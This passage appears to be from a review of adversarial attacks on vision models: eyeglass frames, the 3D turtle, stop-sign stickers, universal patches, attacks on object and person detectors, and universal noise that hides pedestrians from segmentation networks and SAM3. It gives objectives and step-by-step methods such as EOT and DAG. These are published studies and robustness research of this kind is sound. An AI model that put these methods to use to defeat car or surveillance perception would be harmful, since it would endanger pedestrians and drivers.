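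*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) confined the adversarial change to printed eyeglass frames. A face-recognition network misidentified three of the researchers at least 80% of the time when they wore frames computed with full knowledge of the network. Attempts to pass for a particular other person succeeded 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the wearer and the target. The frames are partly a disguise, because they cover the area around the eyes, which *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) describes as very informative for recognising faces.

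Standard adversarial examples often stop working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem with expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), the log-probability of the target class y. In front of a camera, however, the classifier receives t(x′), where t stands for some combination of rotation, shift, lighting and noise. EOT draws t from a distribution T, which the attacker chooses, and maximises

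E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where E is the average over t. The first term is the average log-probability of the target class. The second is the average visible difference d between the altered and unaltered versions, and λ determines how much that difference counts.

The logarithm penalises failures heavily. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from two viewpoints and 0.01 from a third, while another gives it 0.6 from all three. The first pattern has the higher average probability, 0.66 against 0.60. But its average log-probability is −1.54, compared with −0.51 for the second, so the first term of EOT is higher for the second pattern, which works from all three viewpoints.

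An attacker cannot compute the average over all transformations, so at each step they sample some and follow the average gradient. This also works for solid objects, because each pixel of a simple 3D rendering is a weighted sum of the colours on the object's surface. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle, the chosen target, in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled a baseball as espresso in 59% of photographs and correctly in 10%. They found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, so the change is harder to keep faint if the attack has to work with a moving camera.

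The turtle was specially manufactured, but in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They optimised the stickers on photographs of signs under varied conditions as well as on synthetic transformations, which can miss physical effects. A classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour.

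These rates depended on favourable conditions. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, on 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on average. Some attacks also succeeded only by a small margin. For a picture taken from five feet away at 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

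### One patch for every scene

The glasses, the turtle and the stickers each belonged to a particular face or object. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that an attacker could place in any scene without knowing what else was there. They wrote the pasting step as an operator, A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t to the patch p and places the result at location l in the image x. The patch they sought maximises

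E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))].

The parts of this objective are as follows:

- Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class ŷ, such as toaster, when it receives the patched image.
- The image x comes at random from a set of training photographs.
- The location l is random, so the patch cannot depend on being in one place.
- The transformation t is a random rotation and change of scale, as in EOT.
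- E is the average over all of these choices, and the optimiser changes only p.

Unlike the objective used by Athalye and colleagues, the patch objective does not penalize an unusual appearance. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the method as combining EOT with the technique used to make the eyeglass frames.

Averaging over images makes the patch universal. A patch trained on a single photograph can come to depend on details of that photograph, such as a nearby edge that happens to help, which are missing from other backgrounds. When the background changes at every training step, the gradients that depend on one background tend to cancel, and the patch accumulates features that raise the toaster score almost anywhere.

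Karmon and colleagues' experiments show how much it matters to train a patch on many images and positions. A patch they trained for one image and one position stopped working when they moved it by a single pixel. It also failed on other images unless they copied some of the surrounding picture with it. They then trained patches on 100 images at random positions. On new images, these patches gave the target class a score of at least 0.9 at an average of 83% of positions. Both kinds of patch used pixel values outside the normal range, so nobody could print them, but the comparison still isolates the effect of the training.

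### Toaster patches and a real toaster

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the white-box ensemble test, they trained one patch on all five and averaged its success over the same five. In the single-model test, they trained and tested a patch on one network. In the black-box test, they trained a patch on four and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they used a picture of a real toaster to measure how much of the effect comes from adding a toaster to the scene.

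For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images. With that many images, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about three points. Karmon and colleagues read the published curves as showing that a white-box patch needs to cover about 10% of the image to succeed around 90% of the time. The real toaster succeeded much less often. Brown and colleagues also disguised some patches by optimising them to resemble a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign. Karmon and colleagues estimate that these need to cover about 35% of the image for a similar success rate.

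The physical demonstration used a tabletop with a banana and a notebook. VGG16 classified a photograph of the scene as a banana with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed patch on the table without covering the banana, VGG16 classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the networks they had used to train the patch. They published no success rate for the printed patch across many scenes, and they advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

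Brown and colleagues then tried the patch on Demitasse, an object-recognition phone app they had not used in training. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest that printing may have degraded the colours, since they had not adjusted the patch for it. Of all their tests, this one gave the weakest result and most closely resembles an attack on an unfamiliar robot.

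Universality could still help attackers by letting them divide the work. One person with the necessary skills can compute and publish a patch, and others only need to print it.

### Does the patch win by being salient?

Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because it is far more salient to the classifier than any real object. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the classifier must learn to pick out the most salient one. They therefore predicted that a detector or segmentation network, which does not have to choose a single object, would label a toaster patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the image.

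LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise) gave reasons to doubt the explanation. Karmon and colleagues used squares covering only 2% of the image, placed in a corner to avoid hiding the main object. With valid pixel values, universal patches produced the chosen label in 74.1% of attempts on new images. These patches could be smaller than Brown and colleagues' because they targeted one known network and did not have to work after rotation, rescaling or printing. Success also depended heavily on the classes involved. The baseball patch worked on nearly everything and the volcano patch on very little, while almost no patch worked on pictures of academic gowns.

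Karmon and colleagues then used the network's gradients to try to locate the cause of the error. They adjusted all the pixels in patched images step by step until the original label returned. For patches with valid pixel values, the square with the greatest total adjustment overlapped the patch in only 5.4% of cases. If the patch dominated the network's decision, one might expect the largest adjustments to fall on it. They concluded that the patch is not particularly salient to the network.

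That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A square placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so 5.4% is low but still twice the rate expected by chance. More importantly, the test finds the pixels where a small change most easily restores the label, which may not be the pixels that caused the error. The patch must have caused the error, because it was the only change to the image.

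A different measure, Grad-CAM, gave nearly the opposite result. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the image regions that raise the score of a given class. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, found that an ordinary targeted patch covering 8.2% of the image received 76% of the heat. They then trained patches with an added penalty for heat on the patch itself. These received only 6.8% of the heat, less than their share of the area, but still produced the chosen label on 78% of images. Subramanya and colleagues infer that Grad-CAM can miss the true cause of a prediction. A heat map therefore cannot establish whether a patch works by being salient.

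Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, describe the salience idea more concretely. To some extent, they write, the attack places a high-confidence "deep net toaster" in the picture, which overrides everything else even if people see no toaster. Many patches resemble their targets, and Karmon and colleagues noticed fur, eyes and beaks in theirs, but a patch can work without this resemblance. For each method it compared, *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) collected 250 successful universal patches that the network did not classify as the target when shown alone. Because the collection was selective, it shows that such patches exist, but not how common they are.

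The network's internal features give better evidence for something like salience. *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that universal patches usually produce very large feature vectors in the deep layers of convolutional classifiers. Many of these classifiers average their features over all positions before choosing a class, so a small patch can outweigh the rest of the scene, regardless of what a gradient map shows. For example, if the last layer has 49 positions and the patch controls four of them with features 20 times as large as the others, the patch contributes 80 units to the sum, while the other 45 positions contribute one unit each.

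### Patches against object detectors

A detector draws a box around each object and names it, so it can be used to test Brown and colleagues' prediction. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the objects in each class without raising false alarms. According to the 2022 survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Song and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a physical patch attack on detectors. They made detectors miss stop signs and report objects that were not there.

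Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, ran the detector Faster R-CNN on a scene with the original toaster patch pasted in. The detector still recognised all the objects, as Brown and colleagues had predicted. Liu and colleagues point out that Faster R-CNN classifies about 20,000 candidate regions, far more than a patch designed for one decision can influence.

They then trained a patch on the detector itself to make the patch the only object it would find. With this small patch in the corner, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 75.1% to 0.98%. Patches trained on a second detector, YOLO, were almost as damaging to Faster R-CNN.

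Lee and Kolter found a serious flaw in that experiment. Liu and colleagues had not limited the patch to valid colours, so their attacked inputs were not real images. With the limit in place, the DPatch method reduced the mAP of YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, only from 55.4% to 39.6%. Lee and Kolter think the method's objective partly explains this limited effect, because it rewards the detector for finding the patch and barely penalises it for finding other objects.

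Their own attack directly maximised the detector's error on the real objects, averaged over random images, positions and transformations as in EOT. It reduced mAP to 13.8% with patches covering roughly 4% to 8% of the image. When they printed a patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam, the detector missed objects that the patch did not touch. The effect was weaker on distant objects, and the patch failed against some objects that the detector had recognised with high confidence.

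The prediction therefore does not hold for detectors in general. A toaster patch trained on classifiers may not affect the detection of other objects because its training objective does not include them, but an attacker can choose a different objective. Segmentation networks need a separate test, since the receptive field limits how far from a patch the labels can change.

A patch can also hide the person carrying it from a detector. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, were the first to try this on a class as varied as people, whose clothing, pose and build make them look far less alike than stop signs. They designed a patch about 40 centimetres square to be held in front of the body. YOLOv2 gives each candidate box an objectness score, the estimated probability that it contains any object, and separate scores for the classes. The researchers tried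 lowering each kind of score and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Trained to lower both scores | 39.3% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The first figure is 100% because the detector's own output on the unaltered images was used as the correct answer. Results with the random-noise patch show that covering part of the body accounts for about 13 of the 74 points lost to the best patch. Lowering only the "person" score worked poorly and tended to replace that label with another. One patch trained to lower both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

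All of these rates come from patches inserted digitally. A printed patch seemed to work well on video, but Thys and colleagues gave no success rate for it. They also found that it had to be held in the right position. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design.

Printing a patch can also remove its effect entirely. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes patches that disrupted detection in digital tests but did not work as intended in any frame of drone footage, even when a patch four feet square was placed on the roof of a Jeep.

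### How patches capture attention

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, but patches can also fool transformers, which many newer vision systems use. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports high success rates against both kinds of ImageNet classifier for targeted patches made without access to the target model. But its generator makes a new patch for each image, so the attacker needs to know the scene.

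A vision transformer turns each small square of the image into a vector called a token. It computes a query and a key for every token, takes the dot product of each query with every key, and converts each query's scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much information from the other tokens goes into each token. Because the conversion is exponential, one key can receive nearly all of the weight. If it scores 8 and 100 others score 0, it receives about 97%.

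Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that attention can help or harm vision transformers. When they damaged a few squares of an image with natural corruptions, the transformers largely ignored those squares and did better than convolutional networks. But when they optimised the squares adversarially, attention shifted towards them and the transformers did worse.

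In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) optimised a patch to move one token's key towards the cluster of queries, which made all of the queries attend to that token. DETR, a transformer-based detector, then missed the other objects in the image. Attention is close to Brown and colleagues' idea of salience, but it can be measured. The missed objects contradict their prediction that the rest of the image would be safe.

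*Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that the method applies only where every token can attend to every other. Many recent detectors use deformable attention, which samples just a few positions, so attackers had to develop a separate method that redirects this sampling towards the patch. In robot control, *DRIFT* (2026) measured how a policy distributed its attention across the camera image when processing the word "bowl", which named the object to grasp. A patch covering 3.5% of the image tokens drew 28% to 33% of that attention, compared with 1.7% for the same region without the patch.

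## Attacks that change the label of every pixel

An attacker only has to change one label to fool a classifier. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, so a street image of 1024 by 512 pixels has 524,288 labels, and a single perturbation has to change many of them at once. Three papers from 2017 showed that faint digital noise can do this. In one, the noise made a network mislabel nearly all the objects in a photograph. In another, it removed the people from a network's labeling of a street scene. The third presented noise patterns that also work on new images.

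### One perturbation for half a million labels

*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) describes the attack as an optimisation problem with one constraint per pixel. For a full-size 2048 by 1024 Cityscapes image, that is more than two million constraints, whereas an attack on a classifier has one. The attacker cannot satisfy them one by one, because the receptive fields of nearby pixels overlap and a change that helps with one label can affect thousands of others. For this reason, Metzen and colleagues had not assumed that universal perturbations existed for segmentation networks.

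They describe the conflict as competition between pixels. Suppose the labels of pixels A and B both depend on the same input value v, and the network already gives A the label the attacker wants. Raising v by one step would make the network more confident about A, which lowers A's loss by 2, but it would raise B's loss by 1. An attack that minimizes the total loss will raise v, because the total falls by 1. This doesn't change A's label, and it pushes B further from its target.

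Metzen and colleagues dealt with this by setting a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives that pixel its target label with a confidence above 0.75. In the example, A's loss becomes zero, so the attack lowers v to reduce B's loss. If the network's confidence in A's target label then falls below 0.75, A's loss counts again.

The problem is worse for untargeted attacks. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) traces this to the cross-entropy loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to a pixel's correct label, the derivative of the loss with respect to that label's logit has a size of 1 − p. A correctly labeled pixel with p = 0.99 therefore has a weight of 0.01 in the gradient, while a pixel that the attack has already caused to be mislabeled, with p = 0.01, has a weight of 0.99, which is 99 times as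 much. As a result, the attack uses its perturbation budget to increase the loss on mislabeled pixels instead of changing the labels that are still correct. This does not matter with an image classifier, which gives each image only one label, because the attack has succeeded as soon as that label changes.

According to *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023), the same imbalance is why ordinary PGD needs so many iterations against segmentation networks. Attacks developed after PGD, such as *SegPGD* (2022), split the loss into one part for correctly classified pixels and another for misclassified ones.

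Leaving the fooled pixels out of the loss can make an attack much stronger. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that differ only in their loss, each run for 300 iterations. On a Cityscapes network with a budget of a quarter of a step, plain cross-entropy reduced mIoU from 68.6% to 12.9%, and cross-entropy without the fooled pixels reduced it to 5.0%. On an adversarially trained Pascal VOC network, leaving them out helped at a budget of 12 (mIoU fell to 10.1% instead of 23.2%) but not at 4 (65.8% instead of 65.5%). At the smaller budget the network still labelled 89% of pixels correctly, so there were few fooled pixels to leave out.

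If an attack ignores pixels it has already fooled, a later step can restore their correct labels. Croce and colleagues warn that the attack can then oscillate, fooling some pixels while others revert.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had already built an attack that ignores fooled pixels. They called it Dense Adversary Generation, or DAG. For a segmentation network, it works as follows:

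1. Pick a wrong class at random for each class in the image. If the wrong class for dog is train, the attack will push every dog pixel towards train.
2. Find the pixels that the network still labels correctly. These form the active target set.
3. For each active pixel, compute the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the gradient of the correct class's logit, and add up the results:

   r = Σ (∇f_wrong − ∇f_correct), summed over the active pixels.

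4. Rescale r so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and add it to the image.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the active set is empty or after 200 iterations.

The final perturbation is the sum of all the rescaled steps. Each step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, unlike the sign step of FGSM, so some pixel values change much more than others.

DAG computes each step only from the active set, the pixels that the network still labels correctly, so pixels that are already fooled have no influence. A pixel leaves the set as soon as its label is wrong, even if the new label is not the one chosen in step 1, and it returns if a later step restores the correct label. The attack therefore pushes pixels toward the chosen wrong classes but does not require them to get those labels. DAG also uses logits, which count equally for every active pixel, however confident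 the network is. Cross-entropy would give almost no weight to a pixel that the network labels correctly and confidently.

DAG also has no epsilon, or fixed limit on how much a pixel can change. Its maximum of 200 steps of 0.5 could change a pixel value by 100, but most runs ended much earlier. The average was 32 steps on a fully convolutional network built on AlexNet and 54 on one built on VGG16, and fewer than 1% of images still had active pixels after 200 steps. For the VGG16 network, the root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 255. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers would erase many changes of that size, and Rony and colleagues point out that DAG does not round them.

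### Results and the shuffled control

On 736 Pascal VOC images, DAG reduced the mIoU of FCN-VGG, which is based on VGG16, from 65.49% to 4.09%, and that of the AlexNet version from 48.04% to 3.98%.

These scores of about 4% probably come almost entirely from background pixels, which Xie and colleagues left out of the attack for simplicity. "Every pixel" in this section's title therefore means every pixel of an object. With 20 object classes and one background class, a network that scored zero on all the objects and 86% on the background would have an mIoU of 86/21, or about 4.1%, so a score near 4% does not mean that 4% of each image kept its correct labels.

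Xie and colleagues tested whether any noise of this size would lower the score as much by randomly shuffling the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image. Over three repetitions, FCN-VGG's average score was 65.47%, only 0.02 points lower than without noise.

The shuffled noise contains the same numbers as the original, so it has the same size under every norm. The control therefore shows that the arrangement of the noise, not its amount, causes the failure. But shuffling both breaks up the pattern within the noise and destroys its alignment with the objects in the photograph, and the control cannot show which of these the attack depends on. This matters for a physical attack because an attacker who puts a pattern in front of a camera can choose the pattern but can rarely align it with the scene to the exact pixel.

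DAG showed that such perturbations exist, but not how small they can be. Rony and colleagues call it greedy because it keeps adding gradients until enough pixels are mislabeled, without minimizing the total change. To mislabel 99% of the pixels for DeepLabV3+ trained on Cityscapes, DAG typically had to change at least one pixel value by about 6 steps. Rony and colleagues' own attack needed a maximum change of only 0.24 steps, which rounding to whole steps would erase.

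### Transfer across networks and tasks

Xie and colleagues then added perturbations made on one network to the input of others. The table gives the mIoU of six segmentation networks on the same 736 images. DeepLab is a newer design than the fully convolutional network. The name after each hyphen is the network's backbone, the classifier it is built on.

| Network attacked | No noise | Noise from FCN-AlexNet | Noise from FCN-VGG | Both added together |
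|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-AlexNet | 48.04% | 3.98% | 46.21% | 4.83% |
| FCN-AlexNet, larger training set | 48.92% | 7.94% | 47.38% | 8.55% |
| FCN-VGG | 65.49% | 64.82% | 4.09% | 4.23% |
| FCN-VGG, larger training set | 67.09% | 66.54% | 16.36% | 17.59% |
| DeepLab-VGG | 70.72% | 70.18% | 45.16% | 43.95% |
| DeepLab-ResNet-101 | 76.11% | 75.45% | 73.98% | 73.26% |

The noise transferred very well to a network with the same design but different training data. It transferred partly to a different design with the same backbone, and hardly at all to a network with a different backbone. An attacker who knows which public classifier a robot's vision system is built on therefore has a large advantage.

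Xie and colleagues also used DAG on object detectors, where the attack has to change the labels of candidate boxes instead of pixels. The noise can make a detector propose new boxes that the attack didn't target, so the researchers made the detector keep about 3,000 overlapping boxes per image instead of 300, and attacked those that matched an object. The attack reduced the mean average precision of a VGG16-based Faster R-CNN from 69.14% to 5.92%.

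They then tested noise made for each task on the other, using a smaller set of images. Noise from that detector reduced FCN-VGG from 54.87% to 43.06%, while noise from FCN-AlexNet, which performs the same task as FCN-VGG, only reduced it to 54.08%. Noise from FCN-VGG reduced the detector's score from 68.88% to 56.33%.

Adding the perturbations from two networks fooled both, as the last column of the table shows. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that a perturbation made for one backbone barely affects another, so the two do not interfere. They recommend such sums for black-box attacks, but the evidence for this is mixed. Against DeepLab-ResNet-101, whose backbone was not among the sources, the sum was less than a point more effective than the perturbation from FCN-VGG alone. The best result against a backbone not among the sources came from adding the perturbations from four networks, which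 reduced a ResNet-based detector's score from 80.20% to 64.52%, compared with 73.86% for the most effective single source. That test used only 110 images, and the summed perturbation was also stronger than those from single sources.

### Erasing the people from one image

A segmentation map full of errors is easy to recognise as a failure. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) aimed to produce a map that mislabelled only people.

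They attacked a fully convolutional network trained on Cityscapes. They started from the network's prediction for the unaltered image, because an attacker would not have the true labels. Wherever the network had predicted a person, they replaced the label with that of the nearest pixel from another class, so a pedestrian's legs might be relabeled as road and the upper body as building. They left all other labels unchanged. They then used the edited map as the target of an ordinary iterative attack, which changed each pixel value by at most one step per iteration.

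With a perturbation budget of about 10, the attack changed the labels of over 85% of the person pixels, while over 97% of the other pixels kept theirs. Fischer and colleagues then deleted the noise everywhere except on the people. The remaining noise could still hide most of the person pixels, but it was less effective at small budgets, so the noise around the people had contributed to the attack. They had computed the noise for the whole image, and an attack designed for the smaller region from the start might have done better.

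### One noise pattern for every street

Computing a new perturbation for each image is impractical against a moving camera. Bär and colleagues give the example of a car camera that records 20 frames per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds to compute each attack. Rony and colleagues report that attacks with hundreds of iterations can take tens or hundreds of seconds per image on large segmentation networks.

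Metzen and colleagues, the same four researchers who developed the person-hiding attack, therefore looked for universal perturbations. They start with an empty noise pattern and add it to every training image. They then average the gradients of the loss over the images, use the average to take an ordinary targeted sign step, and repeat this 60 times. The method needs a collection of street images and access to the network, but no human labels.

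In another experiment, they made the network output the same street scene whatever image it was given. The target was the label map of one Cityscapes image from the city of Mönchengladbach. They computed the noise on all 2,975 training images, then added it to the 500 validation images. With a budget of 10, the network gave 91.0% of validation pixels the label from the target map. The rate on the training images was 92.7%, so the noise worked almost as well on images that had not been used to compute it.

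Part of that agreement would exist without an attack. Most Cityscapes images have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so any two label maps will match at many pixels, and the success rate includes these matches. This affects the 60.9% result for a budget of 2 more than it affects the result for a budget of 10.

The noise looked like a faint drawing of the target. Where the target had buildings and fences, the noise consisted mostly of horizontal and vertical edges. When the researchers gave the network the noise without a photograph, its output strongly resembled the target scene. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits these networks' useful ability to recognise objects even at low contrast. The network may therefore respond more to the faint street in the noise than to the clear one in the photograph.

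This result also helps answer the question that the shuffled control left open. The Mönchengladbach noise has a definite pattern that is unrelated to the objects in the validation images, yet it still controls most of the labels in those images. An attack can therefore work through its pattern alone, without being aligned with the objects in a photograph. The noise is still aligned with the image frame, because the attacker adds each noise value to the same pixel position in every image.

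An attack that makes the system report the same scene in every frame would be useful against a surveillance camera that always points the same way. The researchers imagine burglars robbing a jewellery shop while the system reports an empty room. On a moving car, the output would soon look implausible because the reported street would never change.

### Hiding pedestrians in every image

For a moving camera, Metzen and colleagues again hid pedestrians, but with a single noise pattern for all images. As before, they used nearest-neighbour targets, which they computed for the 1,700 training images that contained pedestrians. At a budget of 10, the noise hid 92% of pedestrian pixels in the validation images and kept the labels of 86% of the background pixels.

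Pedestrians take up so little of a street scene that an attack that weights every pixel equally will mostly work on keeping the background's labels unchanged. Metzen and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss of each pedestrian pixel by a weight ω and the loss of each background pixel by 1 − ω. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 200 of which show pedestrians, and every pixel has the same loss. With equal weights, the pedestrians account for 2% of the total. With ω = 0.9999, they contribute 200 × 0.9999 = 199.98 and the background contributes 9,800 × 0.0001 = 0.98, so the pedestrians account for about 99.5% of the total.

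The table lists each weight the researchers tried, with the pedestrians' share in this example and the actual results on the validation images.

| Weight ω | Pedestrians' share of the loss in the example | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 15.5% | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 66.9% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 95.3% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 92% | 86% |

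All five attacks used the 0.75 cutoff, which removes background pixels that the network confidently labels as intended. The first row shows that the cutoff alone was not enough. The noise also disturbs the background, and each disturbed pixel that falls below the cutoff competes with the pedestrian pixels again.

A larger budget helped only up to a point:

| Budget ε | Fixed scene: pixels with the target label | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
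|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

At a budget of 10, the noise hid essentially all the pedestrian pixels in the training images. The 8% it missed in the validation images therefore come from overfitting, which a larger budget does not fix. To limit overfitting, the researchers had repeated a pattern of 512 by 512 pixels side by side, which halved the number of values the attack could adjust. Smaller patterns hid more pedestrians but damaged more of the background.

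The damage to the background has a different cause. The noise preserved only 87% of the background even on the training images, so the attack could not fully achieve both aims at once. Noise computed separately for each image achieved both almost perfectly.

Even at 86%, about 73,000 of an image's 524,288 labels change if nearly the whole image is background. Metzen and colleagues concede that the resulting label map looks patchy and would probably make a person suspicious on closer inspection.

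In the 92% figure, a pedestrian pixel counts as hidden whether its label changed to road or only to rider. The figure is also relative to the network's own output before the attack, so it excludes pedestrians the network had already missed.

### Breaking a model and steering it

Both kinds of noise worked without adjustment on street images from another dataset, CamVid. The fixed-scene noise gave 78% of pixels the target label, and the pedestrian noise hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. These tests used different images but the same network.

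The result was very different when Metzen and colleagues used the fixed-scene noise, made on the fully convolutional network, against PSPNet, a stronger segmentation network with another design. PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, below the roughly 10% that Cordts and colleagues got without looking at the image. But the overlap between PSPNet's output and the Mönchengladbach scene was only 9.5%, so the noise ruined the correct segmentation without producing the attacker's target.

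The noise made PSPNet mislabel pixels but did not make it produce the labels the attacker wanted. Causing errors is easier because any of the 18 wrong Cityscapes classes will do at each pixel, whereas a targeted attack needs one particular label at each pixel, and the labels must together form a believable scene. Dong and colleagues found a similar gap with classifiers, where untargeted attacks often transferred and targeted ones rarely did. Although the PSPNet result comes from a single pair of networks and a single target, it is consistent with that finding.

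Even with full access to a network, steering it toward chosen labels can be harder than causing arbitrary errors. The difficulty depends on how much the target differs from the network's original prediction. On Cityscapes, Rony and colleagues tried to turn every image into a typical street layout, and their attack on DeepLabV3+ needed a median change of 1.15 steps, compared with 0.24 for arbitrary errors. On Pascal VOC, where the target was all background, steering the same kind of network took slightly less noise than causing arbitrary errors (0.25 against 0.32), because much of a typical image is already background and the attack had fewer labels to change.

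An attacker can break a network while knowing very little about the scenes it will see. Bär and colleagues tested Fast Feature Fool, which computes universal noise without any images by driving up the average activation in every layer of the network. With a budget of 10, the noise thoroughly corrupted the output of ICNet, a fast segmentation network for driving, in all four street scenes they show, and the cars and pedestrians disappeared along with much else.

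Rony and colleagues note that untargeted attacks can produce unrealistic maps that a system could easily filter out or reject. But a car that rejects its camera's output still has to do something, such as stop, so an untargeted attack can be enough for an attacker who wants to cause disruption. An attacker who wants the car to drive on as if the road were clear has to control which labels the network outputs. So far, the evidence that attackers can do this comes from attacks on the same network they used to compute the noise.

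### Universal noise against current models

Newer segmentation models have the same weakness as the fully convolutional network of 2017. Many no longer use a fixed list of classes. SAM3, the latest in the Segment Anything series, takes a short phrase such as "yellow bus" and outlines every object in the image that matches it.

SAM3 computes a presence score, its estimate of whether the requested object is in the image, and multiplies the score of every candidate outline by it. If the presence score is 0.95, a candidate with a score of 0.9 gets a final score of 0.855. If noise lowers the presence score to 0.4, the final score is 0.36, and the model discards the outline because it is below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the presence score can therefore remove all the pixels of every matching object, however good the outlines are.

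Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, computed a single noise pattern from 100 images, with full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8. Across five datasets, it reduced average precision for the outlines from 59.43% to 18.73%. When the part of the attack aimed at the scores targeted the presence score alone, average precision was still 57.34%, a smaller drop than the arithmetic suggests. Targeting only the candidates' own scores left it at 37.45%, so the full effect depended on targeting both.

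Older universal attacks did not all work well against SAM3. Wang and colleagues adapted an attack made for SAM2, the previous model, and it only reduced average precision to 56.82%. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which introduced that attack, had warned that it might not work directly on traditional segmentation networks. But GRAT, an existing attack which Wang and colleagues also adapted, reduced average precision to 21.76%, so an attacker does not need a method designed specifically for SAM3.

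An attack's effect also depends on how the user asks for an object. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) made one noise pattern for use across different videos and tested it on SAM3 and two variants. When the request was a phrase, average mIoU on video fell from 70.24% to 4.61%. When the user drew a box around the object, mIoU on one of the video datasets fell from 77.88% to 37.27%. A box gives the model the object's location, which probably leaves the noise less to interfere with.

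For models that segment whatever a prompt names, such as SAM3, there is less difference between breaking the output and steering it toward a chosen result. If a user prompts SAM3 for pedestrians and it misses them all, the empty output looks exactly like the correct output for an empty street. An attacker can therefore hide an object by making the model miss it, without having to produce a convincing label map.

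### Getting the noise into the image

All of these attacks add noise to the image after the camera has recorded it. Metzen and colleagues state that their method does not directly allow an attack in the physical world, because the attacker must control the digital image precisely. When they wrote, nobody had presented a practical attack on an automated driving or surveillance system.

Bär and colleagues suggest one way an attacker might get such control. Cars may eventually share sensor data by radio to extend each other's view, and someone who tampers with that data could pass adversarial images to every car in range. Universal noise would suit this attack well, since adding a fixed pattern to each frame takes almost no time. But an attacker who can rewrite the frames could also replace them with a recording of an empty road, so the main advantage of the noise is that a person who checks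 the images will see nothing wrong.

An attacker without access to the data is limited to something like a patch, which has to change the labels of pixels it does not cover.

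## How a small patch changes labels far away from it

An indirect local attack alters pixels in one small part of an image to change the labels of pixels elsewhere in the image. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) gives the example of a sticker on a building that makes a driving system label nearby cars and pedestrians as background. This can only work if the label of a car depends on the pixels of the building.

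### How distant pixels come to matter

Engineers have deliberately made labels depend on distant pixels because context makes segmentation more accurate. In an example from *IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021), nearby water makes a network more confident that an object is a boat, although the boat is not in the water. A network can use such a clue only if it falls within the receptive field of the pixel being labeled, which engineers can enlarge in several ways.

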